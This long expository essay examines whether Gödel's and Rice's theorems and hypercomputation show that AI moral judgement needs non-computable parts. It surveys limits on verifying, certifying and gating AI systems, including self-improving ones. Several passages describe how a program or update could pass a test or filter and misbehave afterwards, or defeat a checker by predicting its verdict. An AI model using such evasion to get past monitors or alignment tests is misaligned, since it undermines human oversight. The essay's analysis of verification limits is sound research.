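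Gödel thought there were no absolutely unsolvable problems, though he had no proof. Lucas points out that if Gödel was right, the mind surpasses machines. Alvir partly shares Gödel's optimism because she sees very little evidence that such problems exist, but she emphasises that mathematical results alone cannot settle the matter.

Gödel's conclusion is not enough to justify adding human judgement to a machine on the grounds that human judgement is non-computable. It leaves open the possibility that there are problems people can never solve, in which case people may have the same limits as machines.

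### From arithmetic to ethics

Elad Uzan's Aeon essay "The incompleteness of ethics" applies Gödel's theorems to AI systems that might one day sentence criminals or allocate medical resources. Uzan compares ethical theories to theories in physics because both derive complex conclusions from a few basic claims. A utilitarian, for example, might start from the axiom that one should maximise overall wellbeing, and a computer could work out what that implies in complicated cases. Uzan asks whether there could be true ethical propositions that no machine could prove, and argues that Gödel's limit on formal proof has deep consequences for ethics. (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* reprints the essay's opening.

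Gödel's first theorem applies to an ethical theory if the theory is a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic. But the unprovable statement it yields is about numbers, for instance that some equation has no solution, so the theorem does not imply that the theory leaves any moral question open.

Making a moral question depend on an arithmetical one can produce an unprovable moral statement. For example, the robot guard should release the engineer if and only if her software is safe. For any sound formal theory, there is some safe program that the theory cannot prove to be safe. If her software is such a program, the theory cannot prove that the guard should release her. This is probably the best case for Uzan's claim, but the theory already contains the right moral principle and lacks only a fact about software.

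Ethical theories also leave questions open for simpler reasons. The rule "keep your promises," for example, does not settle how much someone should give to charity. Gödel's theorem does not explain this kind of incompleteness, because it covers only systems that contain enough arithmetic. *Gödel's Theorem*, a set of notes, gives axioms for kinship networks to show how widely the axiomatic method applies, and such axioms need not include any arithmetic. People often stretch the theorem beyond its scope, and another guide, *Gödel on the net*, consists of responses to common ways of invoking it.

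An unresolved moral dilemma is more like the continuum hypothesis than a Gödel sentence. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians can add an axiom that makes it true or one that makes it false, and Wolchover reports that logicians disagree about which to choose. Anyone who trusts a system's axioms has a good reason to accept its Gödel sentence, but trusting an ethical theory gives no such reason to resolve a dilemma one way rather than the other when the theory does not cover it. People therefore have no Gödelian advantage over machines in resolving such dilemmas.

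Axioms are also harder to trust in ethics. The impossibility theorems of population ethics show that principles can each seem compelling and still contradict one another. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

If Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematics, though, people would have a non-computable ability to recognise certain arithmetical truths, such as that a particular program never stops. This ability would be very useful to the robot guard, but it would not make anyone fair or kind. For example, Oswald Teichmüller, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his generation, led the 1933 student boycott that drove the Jewish mathematician Edmund Landau out of his lecture room in Göttingen.

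Lucas draws the broader lesson that being reasonable does not always mean following a rule. The rules of Peano arithmetic allow one to add either its Gödel sentence or that sentence's negation as an axiom, but only the Gödel sentence is right. He sees something similar in artists such as Titian and Bach, who broke out of their established styles in ways that seem right in retrospect. But a stronger formal system can prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, so someone who accepts the sentence may be following other rules.

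### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Lucas's argument depends on someone vouching that the machine is consistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* formally defines trust using a similar assumption. People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, test results or both. An accurate system may return "don't know" but never gives a wrong answer. A system has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

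The main theorem is that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, where the system always gives a reply, the proof uses a trap like the engineer's. A program asks the system whether the program will stop, then loops forever if the system says yes and stops at once otherwise. An accurate system can never say yes, so the program stops, and people who trust the system can work this out.

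Training a new version of the system to handle this program would not help for long, because one can write another program that calls the new version. The result also holds for systems that sometimes answer at random. The problem also arises with a time limit, so it is not only about programs that run forever. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people can show in a few lines to run for more than T steps, but an accurate system must answer "don't know" unless it works on the question for almost T steps itself. Requiring only that the system's stated probabilities be within 0.25 of the true ones does not avoid the difficulty. Any such system that always finishes must refuse to answer about some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

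The proof is convincing, but it does not give people deeper insight than the machine has, because the program does the opposite of what the system predicts, not of what people predict. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone can see that it is true, and everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently.

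One can set the same problem for a person. Suppose a program emails a woman whom everyone trusts, asks her whether it will stop, and waits a day for her reply. If she says yes, it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. Her friends can give the right answer and she cannot, but nobody would conclude from this that she reasons less well than they do.

The people's proof also holds only if their trust in the system is justified. If the system is less accurate than they think and outputs that the program will stop, the program loops forever and everyone who trusted the system is wrong.

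### Consistent reasoning and "I don't know"

People can usually recognise a problem when it is reworded. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) call this consistent reasoning in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They prove that an AI system that attempts it and always gives an answer must make mistakes.

In one example, a patient needs to receive a total dose of 1 as quickly as possible from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. The best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates were equal, any division of the dose between the treatments would be equally good. A question can also give a rate as a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy, so the same rate can be described in infinitely many ways.

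The paradox concerns a collection of such problems, only one of which has equal rates. If each problem had just one wording, a program could answer them all correctly. It could store an answer to the problem with equal rates, and for each of the others it could calculate the two rates until it found a difference, then choose the faster treatment. But if every wording is allowed, the problem with equal rates has infinitely many wordings, and no program can recognise all of them.

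Someone who knows the code of a system that always answers can make it answer wrongly. They can describe a rate by a program that runs the system on the very question being asked. The calculated rate matches the other rate until the system has chosen a treatment, then differs slightly, so that the treatment it did not choose is faster. Bastounis and colleagues call the result a paradox because the system could have solved every problem in the collection if each had come in one fixed wording.

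They also prove that no other program can reliably detect these mistakes, even with access to a correct solution for each problem. Letting the program make random choices doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with the halting problem. There are also correct answers that no AI system could prove.

A system can avoid this difficulty if it is allowed to say "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues show that a system given a question and a time limit can either give a correct answer with a proof or give up when the time runs out. With enough time, it can solve every problem in the collection except the one with equal rates. It needs the time limit because the questions it can answer form only a semi-decidable set, so no program can tell in advance which questions the system cannot answer. Like people, the system has to try a question before giving up. This result does not support Lucas, because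 it does not suggest that people can do any better.

The mistakes in the medical example would also be harmless. A system that compared the first hundred digits of the two rates could choose the slower treatment only if the two were almost equally fast, and the patient would then lose an immeasurably short time. More generally, when two options are nearly equal in value, choosing the worse one loses little of that value.

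The questions that Bastounis and colleagues construct to defeat a system are also long, because they contain the system's own code. A question written in the programming language MATLAB adds at most about 3,300 characters to that code. If the system had a trillion characters of code, a person reading 25 characters a second would take more than 1,200 years to read the question. Bastounis and colleagues note that the question only needs to contain the code for the part that does arithmetic, and that shorter questions can also cause mistakes.

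Proponents argue that an AI system with human-level intelligence could not set a maximum length for questions, because a person with a scroll bar can find the last digit of a string of any length. But finding the last digit only requires scrolling to the end, and nobody could work out a treatment rate from a trillion characters of code.

Bastounis and colleagues also say that such a system can never be "almost sure", because it either can determine the answer or does no better than a coin toss. This is true only of a guarantee that covers every possible question. A checker could still be right about 99 per cent of the questions people actually ask.

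### AI proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, an Indian Express editorial from that autumn, suggests that Gödel's theorems might still limit what AI can do.

The new proofs do not refute Lucas or Penrose, because neither claimed that any particular theorem was beyond every machine. For any proof, there is a program that prints it. If a computer can check a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms of some formal system, so Gödel never showed that machines could not find it. Likewise, AI's failure to solve a problem is not evidence that Lucas was right.

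But the AI proofs do make Lucas's view of the mind less attractive. He thought that people could always outwit a proposed machine because they are original and can improvise. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, another expert in Wolchover's article, says that solving problems beyond the reach of current methods may require creative new concepts. Programs have now found proofs that had eluded the best mathematicians, so a good deal of mathematical originality must be computable. If people had a non-computable way of seeing mathematical truths, we might expect them to stay ahead of machines on some kinds of problem, which is now harder to believe. Still, such an ability might appear mainly in the choice of axioms, and the AI systems learned from mathematics that people had created.

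Programs can also carry out Gödel's reasoning. Given a description of a formal system, a program can write down the system's Gödel sentence and prove that, if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. A consistent program of the kind Gödel's theorem covers cannot prove its own consistency, but nobody has shown that people can prove theirs either.

AI systems' success in mathematics is weaker evidence about their moral judgement. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so developers can train an AI system on a huge number of attempts and reward only the correct ones. There is no comparable way to check a moral verdict.

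## What can and cannot be verified about a system that judges

Suppose people agreed on a standard for moral verdicts that was exact enough for a program, J, to apply. Given a case and a verdict, J always stops and prints "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A simple J might accept any prison sentence no longer than the legal maximum for the offence. Before relying on an AI system to pass sentences, a court would want to know whether its verdicts were acceptable in every case. No program can determine this for every possible system, even when J is this simple.

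### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input. Returning an acceptable verdict in every case is one example. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines of code, which another program can easily check.

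For the standard J, the proof goes like this:

1. Let Q be a program that returns an acceptable verdict in every case. If every case has an acceptable verdict, Q can simply go through all possible verdicts until J accepts one.
2. Take any program B and any input y. Write a new system, S, which responds to a case by running B on y and then, if B stops, doing whatever Q would do.
3. If B stops on y, S gives the same verdicts as Q, so it meets the standard. If B never stops on y, S never gives a verdict at all, so it does not.
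4. A program that could always tell whether a system meets the standard could therefore examine S and determine whether B stops on y. The halting theorem rules this out.

The argument also works for other behavioural properties. Q can be any program that has the property, as long as a program that never outputs anything lacks it. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

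Nothing in the proof is specific to ethics. If each case were a pair of numbers and J accepted only their sum, the same steps would show that no program can always tell whether another program adds correctly. That would not mean a reliable calculator needs a non-computable component. Rice's theorem rules out a program that can always tell whether another program judges correctly by the standard J. It does not support the premise that sound judgement requires answers no program can give, because the proof starts from Q, a program that judges perfectly by J.

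### What evidence can settle

To meet the standard in every case, a system must never return an unacceptable verdict and must always return a verdict eventually. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) analyses similar requirements for a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run, and its results differ between the two requirements.

A single unacceptable verdict refutes the claim that a system never errs, because J can confirm that the verdict is unacceptable. Even a million acceptable verdicts would not prove the claim, since the next one might be unacceptable. Reading the code does not always settle the question either. Like the engineer's switch software, a system may misbehave only if some program B stops on some input y. To confirm that the system never errs, we would have to confirm that B never stops on y. No method can do this for every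 program that runs forever, because such a method would make the halting problem decidable.

The claim that a system always answers eventually is harder still. An answer in one case proves nothing about the next, and a system that has been silent for a year may answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle uses two systems to prove that no method can confirm every true claim of this kind, or refute every false one:

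- One system ignores the case, runs B on y, and answers if B stops. If B never stops, the system never answers. A method that could always detect a failure to answer would therefore confirm that B never stops.
- The other system numbers its cases. In case n, it runs B on y for n steps, answers if B is still running, and loops forever if B has stopped. It answers every case only if B never stops, so a method that could always confirm that a system answers every case would confirm this too.

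| Claim about an arbitrary system | If false, can evidence always refute it? | If true, can evidence always confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| It answers this case within an hour | Yes | Yes |
| It eventually answers this case | No | Yes |
| It never gives an unacceptable verdict | Yes | No |
| It eventually answers every case | No | No |

An oracle for the halting problem could always determine whether a system ever errs, but not whether it answers every case. Setting a deadline is more practical. If a system is supposed to answer every case within an hour, one late answer shows that it does not.

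Pérez-Acle also proves that evidence can always confirm a requirement on visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour can permanently establish that the requirement was met. For example, a record can show that a program published a signed statement before acting on a particular request, and nothing the program does later will change that. People who want proof of compliance should therefore ask, where they can, for something a system visibly does rather than something it never does. This is not always possible in ethics, where many of the most important requirements are prohibitions.

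These are worst-case results, and hard cases seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and checked whether each performed a forbidden operation. About 1.6 per cent did. Running the programs for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones with 24 instructions, but running them for 128 steps missed none of those that Pérez-Acle could classify. Random programs are not much like AI systems, though, and an opponent who knows the test can always write a program that passes it and misbehaves later.

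### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent AI system is safe, because it could run any program, including one that does harm only if some other program stops.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied that engineers are interested in particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. They drew an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

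CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose which ones to carry out and have reasons for their choices. This part of the reply is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code, though a system that recommends prison sentences has no need to do so. CSER also concedes that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

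What can be proved about a particular program can also change. Consider a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and returns an unacceptable verdict if it finds one. The program never errs if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle used a similar example in November 2026. One could write a similar program for the Riemann hypothesis, because it has an equivalent form that a single numerical counterexample would refute. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. It is now possible to prove that the Riemann program never errs, but the general question of whether a given program ever errs is still undecidable.

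### Systems built from proven parts

Rice's theorem applies to inspecting a system that somebody else has built. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should start from parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which provably have the property.

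It works well for showing that a system always stops. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network of a hundred layers always stops. If its input is always L bits long, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and have J check each output.

Since this would take far too long for most networks, Melo and colleagues suggest adding a filter. J checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any unacceptable output with a default that J accepts. In the sentencing example, the filter could reduce any sentence above the legal maximum to that maximum. Proving that the combined system never exceeds the maximum would not require understanding the network, only showing that it always stops and that the filter works.

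Loops can undermine this guarantee. A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, and an agent that calls the model repeatedly might also go on forever. Developers already limit the length of a model's output. Melo and colleagues would limit agents too, with a counter that eventually forces the system into a final state. They suggest having only about 32 (2^5) final states, so that human specialists can analyse each one. They give 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit on computing time. That is optimistic, because a million computers each performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 years to reach that limit.

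Moral acceptability may be harder to preserve than stopping. For example, two harmless answers can together tell someone how to make a weapon.

The filter also needs a program that can tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones in every case. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this program is the main difficulty, and anyone who had it would already have solved most of the problem of machine judgement. An approximation that uses little compute is not a safe substitute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that nobody can guarantee that an outside filter much weaker than the model will catch every harmful exchange.

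### What a certificate costs

An ideal test of alignment would never certify a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) calls these properties soundness, completeness and tractability, and argues that no test can have all three.

Agarwal assumes that the test must handle a broad class of systems, including large ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Agarwal also assumes that alignment depends on behaviour over the whole range of possible inputs, in the sense that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one respond identically to all of them.

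Checking whether a ReLU network satisfies even a simple condition on its outputs is NP-hard, so no test that is always right can be fast on every network unless P = NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out such a test altogether. But Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly systems of this kind, because they have a limited context and finite numerical precision. Verifying them is therefore limited by computing time, not by undecidability.

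The argument against a fast and sound test relies instead on the limited number of inputs such a test can try. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond differently only to inputs between those two numbers. A test that tries no input in that gap cannot tell the two systems apart, so it must either certify the misaligned one or reject the aligned one. Trying more inputs still leaves some gap where this can happen.

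This limit applies to testing but not to every kind of verification. Anyone who can read the code in the example can look up the threshold and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal maintains that the obstacle would remain even if P = NP, but a fast method for analysing a network's weights would not need to try any inputs. Nobody knows how to determine a language model's moral dispositions from its billions of weights, but the theorem does not rule this out.

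A method can have any two of the three properties. Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou give correct answers about modest-sized networks, but may take exponentially long. Faster tools calculate bounds on a network's output over a limited range of inputs. They never certify falsely, but often reach no conclusion. Benchmarks, human ratings and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) are quick and work on any system, but can pass a misaligned one. Agarwal places all current methods of evaluating alignment in this last group, and thinks anyone making a safety claim should state which property it gives up and which inputs it covers.

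In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A bounding tool certified this bound for regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more. For the whole square, it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002. The network was right on only 95 per cent of test points, so it may have failed somewhere in the square, in which case the tool was correct not to certify the whole square.

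### Finite machines

Real machines are finite, so in principle one can check everything they might do, but Pérez-Acle shows that in the worst case, checking a program in advance takes about as long as running it under supervision. If programs may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can run each one for T steps and see whether it breaks a rule. A gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program, because a program can compute the gatekeeper's decision and then do the opposite, as in the engineer's trap.

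Limiting a program's memory leads to a similar problem. For some programs with m bits of memory, a checker that is always right needs roughly 2^m steps. At 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be much faster.

Some questions about finite machines are undecidable because they concern all such machines at once. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can always tell whether a statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") is true of every finite structure. A finite structure might be a network of computers, together with the facts about which computer supervises which.

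If every computer in a finite network has exactly one supervisor, and no computer supervises more than one, then every computer supervises one. Counting proves this. The same conclusion fails for an infinite network in which computer 2 supervises computer 1, computer 3 supervises computer 2, and so on, because computer 1 supervises nothing. For statements of this kind in general, a search through larger and larger finite networks will find a finite counterexample if there is one, but no method can confirm every statement that has none.

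A promise that a system will be safe on every finite configuration of hardware is therefore like a promise that it will never err. Requiring every machine to halt, as Melo and colleagues do, does not make all such promises decidable. But a court needs a promise only about the particular machines it buys. The counting proof also shows that some promises about all finite networks can still be proved.

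### Systems that rewrite themselves

If a system can rewrite itself, a proof about its current version may not apply to the next one. Suppose a sentencing system provably meets the standard J today, but tonight it will replace itself with the system S from the proof of Rice's theorem. Tomorrow's version will meet the standard only if B stops on y. Therefore, no program can determine, for every system that meets the standard now, whether its next version will.

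A second AI system could supervise the first, but if the supervisor can also rewrite itself, the same question applies to it. It is better to restrict what the system can change. If it can retrain its network but cannot alter the filter or the time limit, the proof about the maximum sentence still holds. Otherwise, people can stop the system after each change until they have checked the new version, or accept less than a guarantee.

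*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The engineer's trap also applies here, since an update can behave badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Making the gate's decisions random does not solve the problem, and keeping its code secret only makes such an update harder to write. The paper notes that its theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, but she would also misjudge an update that learned of her decision and behaved badly only if she had approved it.

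A more cautious gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, rewrites its own code only on this condition. If its proof rules are sound, it never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many good ones.

A gate can also score each update on a fixed set of tasks with a time limit. It will then be correct about whether the score rose, but the score can rise even as the system loses abilities. Suppose a system can do 100 tasks, but all too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and leaves the system unable to do one of the slow tasks at all. After 50 updates, the system scores 50 but can do only 50 tasks. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

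Even small risks add up over many updates. A gate with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a dangerous change at each update has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one over 1,000 updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines when a gate can keep its total risk finite over an endless series of updates while accepting infinitely many improvements.

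### A proof from the builder

Englert and colleagues would require producers to supply a proof with their software. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because nobody then has to analyse an arbitrary program. The producers know why their program should work and can write it in a way that makes a proof possible. The customer only has to check the proof.

Some safe programs will have no proof of safety, but the customer may not need those programs. In Pérez-Acle's analysis, a gatekeeper does its job if it admits every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can treat the rest either way. Linux already works like this with small programs that users want to run inside its kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

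The main obstacle to proving software correct used to be the amount of work it took. The core of the operating system seL4 has 8,700 lines of code. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day's work per line of code. Kleppmann predicted that AI would make this kind of verification mainstream.

Verification has since come to require far less human work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software and got it through 49,280 checks by an automated prover, with 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, whereas a similar job had once taken three specialists five months. In Theorem's *lf-lean* project, AI translated 1,276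 formal statements from one proof language to another and proved the translation correct, with about two person-days of human work. Theorem estimates that this would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

A customer does not have to trust the AI system that wrote a proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, too many for anyone to read, but a small program called the kernel can check every step. Several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, and Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

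However, a proof covers only what its model includes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a security flaw in the software that runs Lean programs. The blogger found it while testing a verified version of the compression library zlib. In Philipp's project, too, the prover missed some defects that only tests or human review revealed.

The software in these examples is also conventional code, and none of the proofs is about a language model's moral verdicts. For now, proofs that take little effort to produce are more useful for the parts around a model, such as a filter, a time limit or a log, than for the model itself.

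### Whether the specification is right

A proof can establish that a system does what its specification requires, but not that the specification requires the right things. For example, a system that gives every convicted person the longest sentence the law allows meets the simple standard J. It would also meet an added requirement that people with the same record receive the same sentence for the same offence.

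A proof is therefore useful only if someone first writes a good specification. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that even designers of ordinary applications cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use them. AI can also write specifications. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that AI agents specified and proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But according to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that leaving the specifications to AI may give developers a false sense of security.

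Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification of a concept like harm can be complete. Young treats the truth about what is harmful as a random variable, O, and the AI system's specification as another, A. The entropy H(O) measures the initial uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; A) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if H(O) is greater than zero, then I(O; A) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

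Information theory alone shows only that I(O; A) cannot be greater than H(O), and the two can be equal. For example, if half the cases in a collection are harmful, in no predictable order, there is one bit of uncertainty about each case, and a specification that classified every case correctly would remove all of it. Young gets the stricter result by assuming that harm is external to the specification, meaning that no specification fully determines it, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

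The conclusion is still plausible. Young says that people have not completely specified harm even within medicine, after thousands of years of trying. Critics of codified ethics, such as McDowell, would expect any attempt to fail in some case.

Young also proves that determining whether a set of ambiguous terms has any consistent interpretation is NP-complete, even when each term has only two possible meanings. An AI system may therefore be unable to check its reading of a long set of principles in a reasonable time. Short sets are easier, since 20 such terms have only about a million combinations of meanings, and a computer can try them all.

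Young's remedy is to build physical limits into machines, such as caps on a robot's speed and force. Like a circuit breaker, these limits work whatever the software commands. They would do little to control a system that only recommends criminal sentences.

More computing power would not make a specification match people's values. With an oracle for the halting problem, a court could determine whether its sentencing system would ever exceed the legal maximum, but not whether five years in prison is a just sentence for theft.

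## Machines that would compute more than a Turing machine

An oracle for the halting problem would let the robot guard find out whether the engineer's software is safe. Turing did not explain how such an oracle might work. Others have since proposed hypercomputers, physical devices that would do what the oracle does, but nobody has built one. A working hypercomputer would make the second premise of the argument for non-computable components true, that something other than a program can give answers that no program can.

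### Machines that keep speeding up

In the early twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl independently imagined a process whose first step takes one unit of time and whose later steps each take half as long as the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … sums to 2, the process would complete infinitely many steps in two units of time.

Ord explains how a Turing machine that sped up in this way could solve the halting problem. The machine writes 0 on a chosen square of its tape, then runs the program in question. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. After two units of time, the square therefore holds 1 if the program stops and 0 if it never does. The machine may change this square only once, because a square that kept switching would have no definite value at the end.

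An accelerating machine that solved the halting problem would not contradict the halting theorem. The proof requires a program that halts after determining that another program never halts. An accelerating machine can determine this only by using all of its own steps, so it has none left in which to halt.

A machine that completes each step in half the time of the last faces severe physical difficulties. If its tape head moved the same distance at every step, it would soon have to travel faster than light. Brian Davies, a mathematician, proposed shrinking the distances as the machine speeds up, but quantum mechanics seems to rule out measuring anything smaller than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. If the first step takes a second, even light would travel less than that distance during the 145th step, and an ordinary computer can perform 145 steps in less than a microsecond.

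### Watching an endless run from inside a black hole

General relativity offers a way to fit an endless computation into a finite wait without speeding up the computer. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run forever while an observer who waits only a finite time can receive signals from every moment of the run. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, work out the details for a slowly rotating black hole:

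1. A computer orbits the black hole and runs the program in question. If the program stops, the computer sends a coded flash of light into the black hole.
2. An observer carrying a copy of the program falls in. She crosses the outer horizon, beyond which nothing can return, and reaches a second, inner horizon after a finite time on her own watch.
3. By then, light from every moment of the computer's endless future could have reached her. If she has seen the flash, the program stops. If she has not, it never does.

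Both the computer and the observer move freely, so neither has to survive extreme acceleration. The black hole must rotate or carry an electric charge, because in one that does neither, the observer would hit the central singularity before signals sent late in the run could reach her.

She might see a stray flash from some other source, but she can check for this. From the arrival time, she can work out at which step the computer would have sent the signal, then run her own copy of the program up to that step. She can't check silence this way, and a computer that broke down after a billion years would also send no flash. She also couldn't report back to anyone outside, so a guard who used this method would learn the answer but could never act on it at the railway.

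Etesi and Németi assume classical general relativity, which leaves out quantum effects. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that these effects defeat the scheme. Black holes slowly evaporate, so the computer would not have infinite time to run. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at the same temperature could prevent this, but the computer would sit in that radiation too. Over an infinite time, it would almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. A proposed principle of quantum gravity also implies that an observer who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up there, at the very point where the absence of a signal would count as an answer.

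Borsten and Kim find similar limits in other spacetimes. Even without a black hole, a traveller who accelerates hard between two meetings with a freely drifting computer ages less than the computer does, so from her point of view it has sped up. But acceleration also exposes her to heat from Unruh radiation. If she can survive a temperature T for a time τ on her own clock, the speed-up factor α obeys ln α ≤ πTτ, in units where the constants of nature equal 1. At room temperature, this would allow a factor of roughly e^(10^14) for every second she travels. That limit is very high, but any finite speed-up leaves the halting problem unsolved, because a program that is still running when they meet again may stop later.

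Part of the case against black-hole computers depends on conjectures about quantum gravity, for which physicists have no settled theory. Borsten and Kim also leave aside observers who consist purely of information. Their argument makes this kind of hypercomputer look very unlikely, but it does not prove that all kinds are impossible.

Showing that the laws of physics are computable would not be enough to rule out hypercomputation. A comment beneath the post *Can somebody explain this to me?* lists four assumptions that would together rule it out: the laws are computable, they cover everything that happens, the state of the universe at one time fixes its state at all others, and measuring that state to finite precision is enough to work out the rest. Malament–Hogarth spacetimes violate the third assumption. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture says roughly that realistic spacetimes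 satisfy it. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) relates the conjecture to hypercomputation.

### Networks with non-computable weights

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied neural networks whose weights can be any real numbers, exact to infinitely many digits. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, presents such a network as a natural model of computing in the brain. Her laboratory's page *Super-Turing Computation* lists the halting problem among the problems such a network can solve.

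The network can store the answers in a weight, w. If we number all pairs of a program and an input, w is the binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if the program in the nth pair stops on its input and 0 if it does not. The network can read the digits one by one by doubling. For example, if w begins 0.011, doubling it gives 0.11, so the first digit is 0. Doubling again gives 1.1, so the second digit is 1. The network then drops the 1 before the point and continues until it reaches the digit it needs.

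Martin Davis, the logician who named the halting problem, objects in *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002) that the weights are in effect inputs. A network that may contain any real number can, unsurprisingly, produce any sequence of answers. He developed the criticism in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), arguing that such networks return only the non-computability that someone has put into them.

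José Félix Costa defended Siegelmann's work on the grounds that the networks' inputs are finite and that the work's interest lies in what the networks can do in a limited time. He did not claim that anyone could build one. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help someone who wants a device, because the builder would already need the answers to set the weight. Finding a suitable number in nature would not help much either. If the length of a one-metre rod encoded the answers, measuring it down to the Planck length would reveal about 115 of them, which a lookup table could store.

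Ord thinks a process that grows extremely fast would be more promising to look for, because it would not have to encode any answers exactly. The Busy Beaver function, BB(n), is the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before stopping, when started on a blank tape. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Suppose a light switches on and off ever more slowly, and its nth interval lasts longer than a computer needs for BB(n) steps. To test whether a machine with n states ever stops, one would run it during the nth interval. If it was still running when the light switched, it would never stop. The method would still work if the light occasionally failed to switch, because that would only make the intervals longer.

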